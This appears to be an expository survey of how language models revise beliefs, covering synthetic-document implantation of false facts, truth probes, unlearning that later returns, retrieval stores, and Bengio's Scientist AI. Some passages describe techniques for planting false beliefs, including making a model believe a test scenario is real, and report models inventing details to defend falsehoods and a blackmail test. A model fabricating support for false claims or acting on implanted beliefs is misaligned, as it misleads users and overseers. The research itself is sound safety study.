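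| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022. | Reports of the event |
| Subtle error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic science |

To test whether a model used an implanted fact, the researchers set tasks that didn't mention it. For example, after implanting the claim that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F, they asked for code to control a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and synthetic documents both did well except on egregious facts, while AlphaEdit did poorly. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at some disadvantage. Because it links one subject to one object, the researchers had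 to break each description into single statements, which often lost important context. However, the ripple tests had already shown the same weakness with much simpler edits.

In one challenge, the researchers told the model that its latest training had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the false fact for four turns. Models given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it and often argued back with details from the invented world. Extra reasoning also made little difference. In tests on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, no more than about 10 per cent of the written reasoning switched from the false fact to the true one or back. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little practice in questioning their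 firmly held beliefs.

The evidence from activations is more mixed. A truth probe trained on ordinary statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, after either prompting or document training. For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but after document training they missed all of those about events after the model's original data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

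A probe's ability to detect an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The researchers found that one of these probes relied partly on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents also used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages did. The probe may therefore have detected the documents' style as well as their falsehood.

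### Why egregious facts stay brittle

A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when researchers asked the model what was wrong with a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. For egregiously false claims, then, a single confident answer is poor evidence of what the model will say when questioned another way.

The original model's probabilities largely predicted which facts would take hold. Before any further training, Slocum and colleagues measured the probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. This explained about 60 per cent of the variation in most of their measures. Training on more documents also helped. The more plausible facts usually took hold after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, while egregious ones continued to take hold more strongly beyond that. Repeating a small set of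 documents was less effective than using a larger set. For one egregious fact, training for the same number of steps on 2,000 documents instead of 40,000 reduced the share of answers that supported it from 80 to 50 per cent.

A likely explanation is that the inverse cube law conflicts with much of the other knowledge in the weights, such as the orbits of the planets and the formulas in physics textbooks. Even 40,000 documents can't replace all of that knowledge, and a request for scrutiny can bring it back into use. The experiments show this pattern but not the mechanism behind it. The model behaves as though basic science were more entrenched than golf news, although nobody gave it an ordering of beliefs. Unlike a reviser in AGM, it keeps both the old law and the new one, and which one it uses depends on the wording of the request.

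### Documents marked as false

Cyc keeps a novel's claims in a separate microtheory, but a language model trained on text has to learn any such separation. To test whether it does, Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every synthetic document. They tried a short warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and a longer one that also identified the false claims.

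The warnings weakened belief in egregious facts and had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and identified the contents as false. But in training, the model's task is to predict the next token. The words "450 °F" still follow "bake the cake at" in a document with a warning, so training still makes them more probable. In principle, the model could learn to predict these words only after a warning, but in the experiment it mostly learned something more general.

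The researchers also rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or no source, and found no strong effect. Earlier work by Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues had suggested that models can learn to give more weight to sources that look reliable. Slocum's result may depend on the setting, since the models had no particular reason to learn which of these sources to trust.

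The model did keep false facts separate when the researchers trained it on conversations that began by stating the facts and instructing it to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer accepted the facts. They suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. A network can therefore learn something like a microtheory, but in these experiments this required an explicit instruction to pretend, and stating that the text was false was not enough.

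### Effects on unrelated answers

Further training can also change answers unrelated to the new fact. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials and won unanimous approval. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model brought up Relyvrio. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced such unrelated mentions. Starting each synthetic document with a fixed marker that the model saw but did not have to predict also helped, because the model learned to raise the subject mainly after that marker. It still mentioned the subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

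A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, looks at changes in what models represent as true. It uses truth probes on two small Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, before and after training on synthetic documents. For each false fact, it compares the implanted claim with 20 statements that the claim should make more likely and with the negations of those statements. The probe's average values for two of the facts changed as follows:

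```
                                  implanted      made more      their
                                  claim          likely         negations
wrong baking advice       3B      0.27 → 0.80    0.48 → 0.75    0.40 → 0.34
                          8B      0.09 → 0.47    0.47 → 0.45    0.40 → 0.35
maths varies by place     3B      0.68 → 0.89    0.64 → 0.74    0.59 → 0.37
                          8B      0.40 → 0.94    0.44 → 0.60    0.54 → 0.28
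```

In the smaller model, the probabilities of related statements moved in the expected direction for both facts, but those of unrelated control statements also shifted. In the larger model, the controls changed little, but the baking advice hardly affected related statements. So a model whose unrelated facts change less may also reflect fewer of a new fact's consequences. The probabilities also do not become coherent, since a statement's probability and that of its negation should add up to 1, but for the baking advice in the smaller model, the two averages added up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 after.

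The post also reports that training on false facts made true and false statements harder to tell apart in general. In the larger model, the gap between the probe's average values for obvious truths and obvious falsehoods fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on travel bookings or ordinary helpful conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so a change of subject may explain part of the effect. The models were small and the lists of statements were short, and a probe can also lose accuracy because training has shifted its input activations.

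### Updating a small part of the network

Since interference comes from shared weights, one remedy is to change fewer of them. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tried this with a model that had a large table of memory slots and used only a few for each input. They updated only the slots that the new facts used much more than ordinary text did. The model learned the new facts as well as it did with full fine-tuning or LoRA, but its score on a separate set of general questions fell by only 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent after full fine-tuning and 71 per cent after LoRA. Catastrophic interference is therefore a serious problem for language models too, but its severity depends greatly on which weights are changed. The method needs a model built with such slots.

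A change can also be small in rank. Slocum and colleagues normally used LoRA changes of rank 64, which means that each change to a table is a sum of 64 terms, each a column multiplied by a row. They found that rank one was enough to implant facts firmly if training went through the documents ten times instead of once. ROME's edits also have rank one, and so did the LoRA edits in the simplified world of Hase and colleagues, where dependent answers almost never changed correctly. The rank of a change therefore can't be what makes a revision shallow. LoRA usually changes many tables and ROME only one, which may matter. The variety of the training text certainly matters. With the number of texts fixed at 40,000, models trained on varied documents used a fact much better in related tasks than models trained on paraphrases of a single description, although both answered direct questions about equally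 well.

### Unlearned facts that return

Developers sometimes want a model to lose knowledge without gaining any, for instance to protect someone's privacy or remove instructions for making a weapon. Researchers call this unlearning, and it is the closest neural-network counterpart to AGM's contraction. A typical method trains the model to give uninformative answers on the unwanted subject and normal answers on everything else.

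In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested whether such training removes the information. They retrained unlearned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have lost, then asked about other facts from the same set, which nobody could have guessed from the retraining. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy. In the same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues found that storing the weights with less precision, a common way to save memory, could bring back much of the unlearned knowledge. Unlearning may change the weights only slightly, and rounding can erase those changes.

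Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut had seen something similar in 1987, when they taught a small network a set of associations, disrupted those by teaching it new ones, and then retrained it on part of the original set. The network's recall of the rest of the set also improved. Learning the new associations had moved the shared weights away from values that suited all the old ones, so moving the weights back for some of the old associations helped the others too. Catastrophic interference can therefore destroy a network's answers without erasing all the information that produced them.

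Doyle's truth maintenance system also keeps withdrawn statements, but it labels them OUT, whereas a model that has gone through unlearning has no label marking what was withdrawn. Leaving the material out of the original training is safer than unlearning it later. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues left out text about biological threats, and their models resisted further training on 300 million tokens of it much better than models that had learned the material and then unlearned it.

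### Training as a series of belief revisions

Aravanis connects further training with the AGM theory directly, but only for what he calls binary networks. Such a network takes inputs of 0 or 1, and its output counts as 1 if it reaches a threshold. If each input stands for a basic statement, each combination of inputs is a possible world. The network's belief set is every statement that is true in all the worlds for which its output is 1.

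In his first example, a network with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, learns to recognise when at least two of them are 1. It passes through four stages:

```
stage   worlds with output 1   belief                           accuracy
1              8               only the truths of logic           50%
2              7               at least one of a, b and c         62.5%
3              6               a or b                             75%
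4              4               at least two of a, b and c        100%
```

Each step here rules out some worlds, which is what adding a belief does. Other updates let new worlds in, which corresponds to contraction. Aravanis proves that, under a certain condition, one lexicographic revision operation and one contraction operation can together reproduce every step of training:

*K*ᵢ₊₁ = (*K*ᵢ \* *p*ᵢ) ÷ *q*ᵢ

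Here *K*ᵢ is the belief set before the *i*th update, and *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are suitable sentences. The condition in effect requires that the network's answer for each input change at most once during training. The three-input network satisfies it. But in catastrophic interference an answer usually goes from wrong to right and back to wrong, which is two changes, so the theorem does not cover that case.

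An earlier theorem by Aravanis covers every update without such a condition. It uses full-meet revision, which discards all the old beliefs whenever the new sentence contradicts them. The theorem explains little, because its sentences are chosen to fit the result. Someone who knows the belief sets before and after a change can find sentences that lead from one to the other, even if the change was random. The sentences in the newer theorem are chosen the same way, and that theorem assumes an initial ordering of worlds instead of deriving one from the weights.

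This is far from an account of language models. Even the second example, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, has 100 black-or-white pixels as inputs, and the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images are too many to check the condition on each. A language model's answers also don't form a belief set that contains all its own consequences, as the model with two laws of gravity shows. Nobody has found that training on a document amounts to revising by what a careful reader would learn from it. Slocum's models mostly came to accept the claims in documents headed by a warning, whereas a careful reader would have learned that those claims were false.

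## Giving a learned model explicit statements

A developer can give a language model a new fact without working out new values for its weights. They can write the fact as a sentence in the prompt, put it in a database that the model searches before answering, or label each statement in the training data by how well it is established. In all three places the statement is explicit, so people can find and remove it. But someone still has to decide the statement's status. As with the labels "known" and "rumour" in a symbolic program, the label matters only if the rest of the system uses it.

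### Text that contradicts the weights

Suppose a user tells a model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and then asks which city it is in. The feed-forward layers push the output towards "Paris", while attention heads can copy "Rome" from the prompt. The answer depends on which effect is stronger.

In 2023 Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick studied conflicts between memorised facts and the prompt, using prompts like "The capital of Poland is London". A model's answer depended strongly on how often the country and the false capital had appeared in its training text. Some attention heads mainly promoted the memorised capital, and others the one in the prompt. Changing the strength of a single head could make the model follow the prompt up to 88 per cent of the time. So a model can switch between its weights and the prompt without anything resembling a judgement about which is more reliable.

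A year later, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou tested six leading models on more than 1,200 questions on topics such as drug doses and Olympic records, supplying documents in which they had altered the answer. The models adopted the wrong answer more than 60 per cent of the time, even when they would have answered correctly without the document. They did so less often when the altered answer was far from the truth, and more often when their initial confidence was low. This is roughly how AGM's epistemic entrenchment should work, although nobody gave the models an ordering of beliefs, and a careful reader would also consider who wrote the document.

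A model that never followed the prompt would be no better, because nobody could use the prompt to correct it. When Cohen and colleagues tested ripple effects, stating the new fact in the prompt scored higher than any of the tested methods that changed the weights. But the correction lasts only while the sentence stays in the prompt. Whoever writes the prompt also decides how the sentence should be taken, often without making it clear. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" could be a correction, the premise of a story, or an error copied from a web page.

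### Withdrawing a conclusion after a new premise

New information can also undermine a conclusion without contradicting any of its premises. Bryan Wilie and colleagues built a test of this in 2024, called Belief-R, from a task that psychologists use with people. A similar example about the tower would begin with two premises:

- If Ben has a ticket, he will go up the tower today.
- Ben has a ticket.

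The model concludes that Ben will go up. It then receives a third sentence, "If the lift is working, Ben will go up the tower today." Most people take this as a hint that a ticket may not be enough, and become less sure. If the third sentence is instead "If Ben has an invitation, he will go up the tower today", they keep the conclusion, because an invitation is an alternative to a ticket. In classical logic, neither sentence affects the conclusion, since adding a premise never removes a consequence. Doyle's system could represent the human response to the lift sentence by putting "the lift is broken" on the conclusion's OUT-list, but someone would have to write that justification, whereas the language model has to infer from the wording that the lift matters.

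Belief-R averages a model's accuracy on conclusions it should withdraw and on conclusions it should keep, so a model that always withdraws scores only 50 per cent. Wilie and colleagues tested about 30 models, which generally did poorly. Those that were good at withdrawing conclusions often withdrew ones they should have kept. These results are now old, but the trade-off is a reason to test newer models on both abilities, since a model that withdraws its conclusion after every new sentence can seem to revise well if it is tested only on withdrawal.

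### Training a model to believe the prompt

Safety testers sometimes need a model to believe something false, such as that it is in real use rather than in a test. Synthetic document fine-tuning can implant such a belief, but every new set of facts requires more training. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any statement placed between "facts" tags.

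They first measured how an ordinary model, Qwen3-8B, treats a false statement between these tags. It sometimes goes along with the statement, but almost always names the prompt as its source. After a user objects twice, it still asserts the false claim in only 0.6 per cent of conversations. Signs of the error also appear in its activations. The researchers used the Jacobian lens to list the ten words that an activation most favoured, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". In the middle layers, the count averaged 0.534 just after a false statement, compared with 0.007 after a true one. The untrained model's behaviour is therefore close to what one would want, since it treats the statement as a dubious report found in the prompt.

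The training was meant to remove this caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas, and for each fact, other models wrote several hundred documents that took it for granted. Each training example was a tagged fact followed by one of its documents, and the model learned to predict only the document. The training data also included true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag were mixed in as well.

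They then tested the model on false facts it had never seen. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact and never mentioned the tag or the prompt, even in the written reasoning. On simple questions, the share of such answers rose from 9 per cent in the original model to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The models also made up details to defend the tagged facts. One answered as if Bill Gates had founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When a user pointed out that Apple's own history begins in California in 1976, it replied that the confusion came from a rebranding in 2006.

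The method worked less well when the model was challenged. After two objections, the trained model kept the false fact in 47 per cent of conversations, while models trained on documents about that one fact kept it more often. The method also worked less well for facts dated after the end of the model's original training. Synthetic documents had implanted such facts easily because the facts contradict nothing in the weights. With this method, however, the model kept attributing them to the prompt, apparently because it had no other source for them.

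In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for using the fact without naming its source. This raised the figure under pressure to 55 per cent. Sutradhar and Roger warn that such a reward may simply teach the model not to mention the tag, so they also rely on the Jacobian lens. For a separate set of false statements, the average counts were:

| | Between the tags | In the prompt without tags |
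|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.46 | 1.74 |
| Trained models | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.31 to 0.34 |

Training the models to trust statements between the tags almost eliminates the signal of falsehood there. It also reduces that signal by about four-fifths for the same statements outside the tags, where the models were supposed to stay sceptical.

Larger models may not respond in the same way. After training, Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90 per cent of the tagged facts, but no more than 20 per cent of its answers did so without mentioning the prompt. It mostly treated the tag as an instruction. In a first trial of the intended use, a tagged statement that a test scenario was real did not clearly change how often the model used blackmail.

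### Replacing an entry in an external store

A prompt has limited room, so developers often keep facts outside the model and fetch the relevant ones for each question. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2020, a program converts the question and every stored passage into vectors, selects the passages whose vectors best match the question, and adds them to the prompt. The original version combined the answers from several passages:

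*P*(answer | question) = Σ *P*(passage | question) × *P*(answer | question, passage)

Suppose someone adds an entry that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome but leaves an old guidebook in the store. The search gives the new entry a probability of 0.7 and the guidebook 0.3. The model answers "Rome" with a probability of 0.8 when given the new entry and 0.05 when given the guidebook. The overall probability of "Rome" is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.575. The answer remains uncertain because the guidebook is still in the store and because the model sometimes answers "Paris" even when given the new entry.

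Replacing the whole store works much better. Lewis and colleagues gave the same model a copy of Wikipedia from either 2016 or 2018, without changing its weights, and asked who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between the end of 2016 and the end of 2018. It correctly named 70 per cent of the 2016 office-holders with the 2016 copy and 68 per cent of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 copy. When the years did not match, it got 12 per cent or fewer right.

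The store can also hold the simple links of a knowledge graph instead of passages, which makes it easier to find every entry about the tower. Suppose that someone replaces Paris with Rome everywhere in the graph. The weights still favour Paris, so the result depends on whether a question leads the program to look up the tower:

| Request | What the search finds | What the weights add | Likely answer |
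|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | The tower is in Rome | Nothing needed | Rome |
| Which country is it in? | The tower is in Rome | Rome is in Italy | Italy |
| What is the most famous tower in Paris? | No tower in Paris | The Eiffel Tower | The Eiffel Tower |
| Plan an evening in Paris. | Restaurants and theatres | The tower at sunset | A visit to the tower |

The second answer is correct because the model combines a fact it has just read with one from its weights. Edited networks often got this kind of question wrong. The last two answers are wrong because the search never returned the new entry, and an empty result doesn't indicate that the model's weights may be wrong.

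Zhong and colleagues reduced this problem with a method they presented alongside their multi-step questions. The model splits a question into smaller ones and drafts an answer to each. A program then searches for the stored correction closest to each smaller question, so every intermediate subject gets its own search, and the model revises its draft if the correction contradicts it. The method did far better than editing the weights, but it still depends on the model to detect the contradiction.

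A more thorough remedy is to keep the fact out of the weights from the start. In 2025 Linxi Zhao and colleagues trained language models on text that contained database lookups. Where a text gives the Eiffel Tower's location, the model learns to write a request for the location, and the database supplies "Paris". Training ignores the model's predictions for the supplied word, so it doesn't adjust the weights to predict "Paris" there. Zhao and colleagues report that their models performed about as well as considerably larger ordinary ones on standard benchmarks, and that deleting a fact from the database made the model lose it. The weights probably still hold some traces of the fact, because a sentence about the tower may also mention the Seine, and nobody can turn every such hint into a lookup.

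### Joining a language model to a belief reviser

When someone changes one entry in a database of facts, nothing keeps the other entries consistent with it, as with the four lines about the Eiffel Tower at the start. In 2021 Nora Kassner and colleagues therefore added a memory called BeliefBank to a language model. It stores the model's yes-or-no answers to simple statements, each weighted by the model's confidence, along with rules that connect them. When the answers break a rule, a solver looks for the set of changes that restores consistency with the lowest total weight.

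Suppose a model gives these answers, and the rules require anything in Paris to be in France if Paris is:

```
The tower is in Paris.      yes    0.90
Paris is in France.         yes    0.95
The tower is in France.     no     0.60
```

The penalty for reversing the first answer is 0.90, for the second 0.95 and for the third 0.60, so the solver reverses the third. BeliefBank also added relevant stored beliefs to the model's later prompts, and the two mechanisms together made its answers more consistent and more accurate.

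AGM needs someone to supply an ordering of beliefs. Here the network's own confidence provides that ordering, so a correction can be rejected when the network assigns more confidence to the original belief. If an operator enters "The tower is in Rome" with a weight of 0.80, and the rules allow only one city, the solver will discard the new entry and keep Paris, which has a higher weight. The operator can prevent this by giving corrections a very high weight, but that amounts to adopting AGM's Success postulate, and mistaken corrections will be accepted as well.

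Kassner and colleagues went further in 2023 with a system in which the language model generates reasons for and against each candidate answer, then reasons for those reasons. A solver again makes the resulting graph consistent. This raised consistency by 8 to 11 percentage points without reducing accuracy. The graph resembles Doyle's justifications, except that a network generates the links, and its rules can be false as easily as its facts. The graph shows how the solver chose an answer, but it may not show how the network would have reached an answer without the solver.

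Another approach leaves the contradictions in place. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other statement. A language model serves as the part of the logic's semantics that assigns truth values to statements. If the model placed the Eiffel Tower in both Paris and Rome, the program would not have to accept unrelated claims as a result. De Kleer's sets of assumptions confined contradictions in a similar way, but they also recorded which assumption was responsible.

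Almeida and Casals argue that the theory of belief bases is now mature enough to build into working agents, and that we can still learn practical lessons from the programs of the 1970s and 1980s. A base would suit a language model well, because it is finite and separates the statements someone entered from those that only follow from them. It is harder to make the model's next answer depend on the base.

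### "X is true" and "someone wrote X"

All these designs add something to a model that learned from text in which measurements, guesses and lies look alike. Yoshua Bengio wants to change the training data instead. He worries that models trained to imitate people also pick up their goals and their readiness to deceive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called Scientist AI, built around a predictor, a network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

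Before training, a program converts all the raw text into records and writes each one either as a fact or as a communication act, which records only that somebody said something:

```
fact                 The sensor on the top floor read 11.4 °C at noon on 3 May 2026.
fact                 2 + 5 = 7
communication act    Marco wrote in a letter in 2025: "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome."
communication act    A novel published in 1998 states: "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo."
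```

Direct measurements, the results of running a program and proven statements count as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as a communication act, with its source and date. Bengio's *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* treats even the claims in scientific papers this way. Marco's letter is then a true record of a false claim, much like the RealWorld line in the Cyc example, which recorded his belief.

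Unlike Cyc, the predictor treats every statement as a random variable, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The dataset *D*ₙ fixes some of these variables, and the rest are latent, meaning that nobody has observed them. Training aims at the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

where *y* is the statement in question, *x* is any further information in the query, and *P*₀ is a prior that favours simple causal explanations. Whenever someone has claimed something, the system must consider "the claim is true" among the possible explanations of why they said it. Other explanations might be that the person was joking or had copied the claim. A user can later ask about the claim in the factual syntax and should get the probability that it is true, not the probability that someone would say it.

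Suppose three websites state that the tower stays open until midnight, and the prior probability that it does is 0.2. A website that checks for itself makes this statement with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false.

| How the websites got their information | Evidence if true | Evidence if false | Probability of midnight opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each checked for itself | 0.8³ = 0.512 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 94% |
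| Two copied the third | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.656 | 0.104 | 61% |

In the last row, multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 4 by 0.656/0.104 gives odds of about 1.58 to 1, or a probability of 61 per cent. MYCIN's certainty factors could not allow for a shared source in this way. A predictor that came close to the posterior would allow for it without anyone writing a special rule.

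### What the Scientist AI papers prove

Bengio and colleagues offer definitions, assumptions and proofs, but no experiments. They list what converting text into records must achieve but give no algorithm for it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio agreed that a rough first version should be possible soon, but described it as a plan. A full test would be expensive because the design calls for training a network from scratch. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on such records could provide some evidence earlier.

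Bengio and colleagues prove that confident errors by the predictor, *Q*, become vanishingly rare with enough training. For a small number *ρ*, such as 0.1, *Q* makes a confident error if it gives a statement a probability above 1 − *ρ*/2 (here 0.95) while the posterior gives it less than 1 − *ρ* (here 0.90). The rule for confident denials mirrors this one. In every such case, *Q* and the posterior differ by more than *ρ*/2, and the proof assumes that differences of any fixed size become rare with enough training. The hard part is getting a real network to satisfy that assumption. Even then, the posterior may be wrong, for instance because the data are poor.

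The guarantee is also deliberately one-sided. Bengio sorts answers into "true", "false" and "unknown", and accepts that the system might have learned more than its explicit statements express. An "unknown" would then give the user little information, but he argues that a confident "true" could still be trusted, given enough data and computation.

New information can enter through *x* without retraining. If a query adds that engineers moved the tower to Rome in 2027, the predictor should conclude that visitors in 2028 will find it in Italy. This does not conflict with a record that places the tower in Paris in 2026. A wrongly certified record is harder to correct because the posterior treats every record in *D*ₙ as certain. No later evidence can lower the record's probability, and a query that contradicts it has no defined answer, so someone would have to delete the record and retrain the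 model. A network only approximates the posterior and might be less rigid, but then the theory no longer describes what it does.

### Who certifies the facts

The factual label therefore counts for much more than "true by default" does in Cyc, and it matters who assigns it. Published descriptions of Scientist AI differ slightly on which statements qualify. Bengio and colleagues reserve the label for measurements, computations and proofs, and treat published theories as claims. Yet they also give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, includes "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Researchers inferred that risk from many studies rather than measuring it directly, and some other causal claims that once had wide support in medicine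 turned out to be wrong.

The interviewer at 80,000 Hours suggested that, in a first version, language models could select the verified facts with some human oversight, starting with statements that 99.9 per cent of people would accept. Bengio replied that this was exactly the plan. It may be a sensible way to start, but near-universal agreement is a fact about what people say, and the design is meant to keep such facts separate from the truth.

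*Truthful AI* (2021) had already discussed a "ground truth process" for deciding whether a statement is unacceptably likely to be false. The process could draw on AI tools and several groups of people, or even be a decentralised prediction market, in which case no single person or group would be responsible for the verdict. For Scientist AI, a conservative rule for labelling statements as factual reduces the danger of accepting false claims, because a false claim recorded as a communication act is only evidence that someone made it. This also gives some protection against people who plant false text on the web. But a stricter rule gives the network fewer examples of the factual label to learn from.

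### Whether the label would carry over to unverified claims

In history, politics and psychology, almost all the records would be communication acts. The network would have learned the factual syntax mainly from mathematics and measurements, and would have to apply it to questions such as why a government fell. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training covers such subjects indirectly, because the predictor must assign a probability to "the claim is true" for every claim that anyone makes.

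This ensures that the network produces a number, but the number may not measure truth. Training provides no correct answer for a latent statement, so its meaning has to come from how it helps explain the records. "The tower is in Paris" explains guidebooks, maps, photographs and ticket sales in many languages, so there is good reason to expect the variable to track the tower's real location. But for a popular misconception, "most people believe this" explains the written record just as well as "this is true". The unlabelled truth probes had the same problem when they learned Alice's opinion instead of the facts. When asked after a talk which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of these latent variables drifts. He and his colleagues call their assumptions on this point empirical, and propose to test them with paraphrases, translations, contradictions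 and pairs of sentences that differ only in syntax.

Evidence from experiments with ordinary language models is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained models on false documents that carried warnings, and the models mostly came to believe the documents anyway. But those models were learning to predict the next word, and Scientist AI would have a different objective. Sutradhar and Roger showed that a model can learn what a label means and apply it to statements it never saw in training. However, they used the label to teach the model to accept falsehoods, and some of the effect spread to unlabelled text.

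In 2025 Tianyu Gao and colleagues trained models on web pages with the site's address at the top. The trained models answered general knowledge questions better when the prompt began with a made-up address that sounded like a quiz site. They had learned what kind of text tends to follow such an address, which is useful, but the address didn't show that anyone had verified the answers.

Existing models also respond to a rough factual syntax in the prompt. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) draws evidence about a statement from the probabilities a model gives it after paired opening phrases, such as "The following statement is factually true:" and the same phrase with "false". If a sentence is four times as probable after the first phrase as after the second, that is evidence that it is true. But in ordinary text, people also write "it is a fact that" before claims that are not facts. Scientist AI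 would reserve the phrase for statements that someone had checked. Researchers could test whether this makes a difference by training one network on labelled records and another on the same text without labels, then comparing them on widespread misconceptions in a subject where neither had seen any verified facts.
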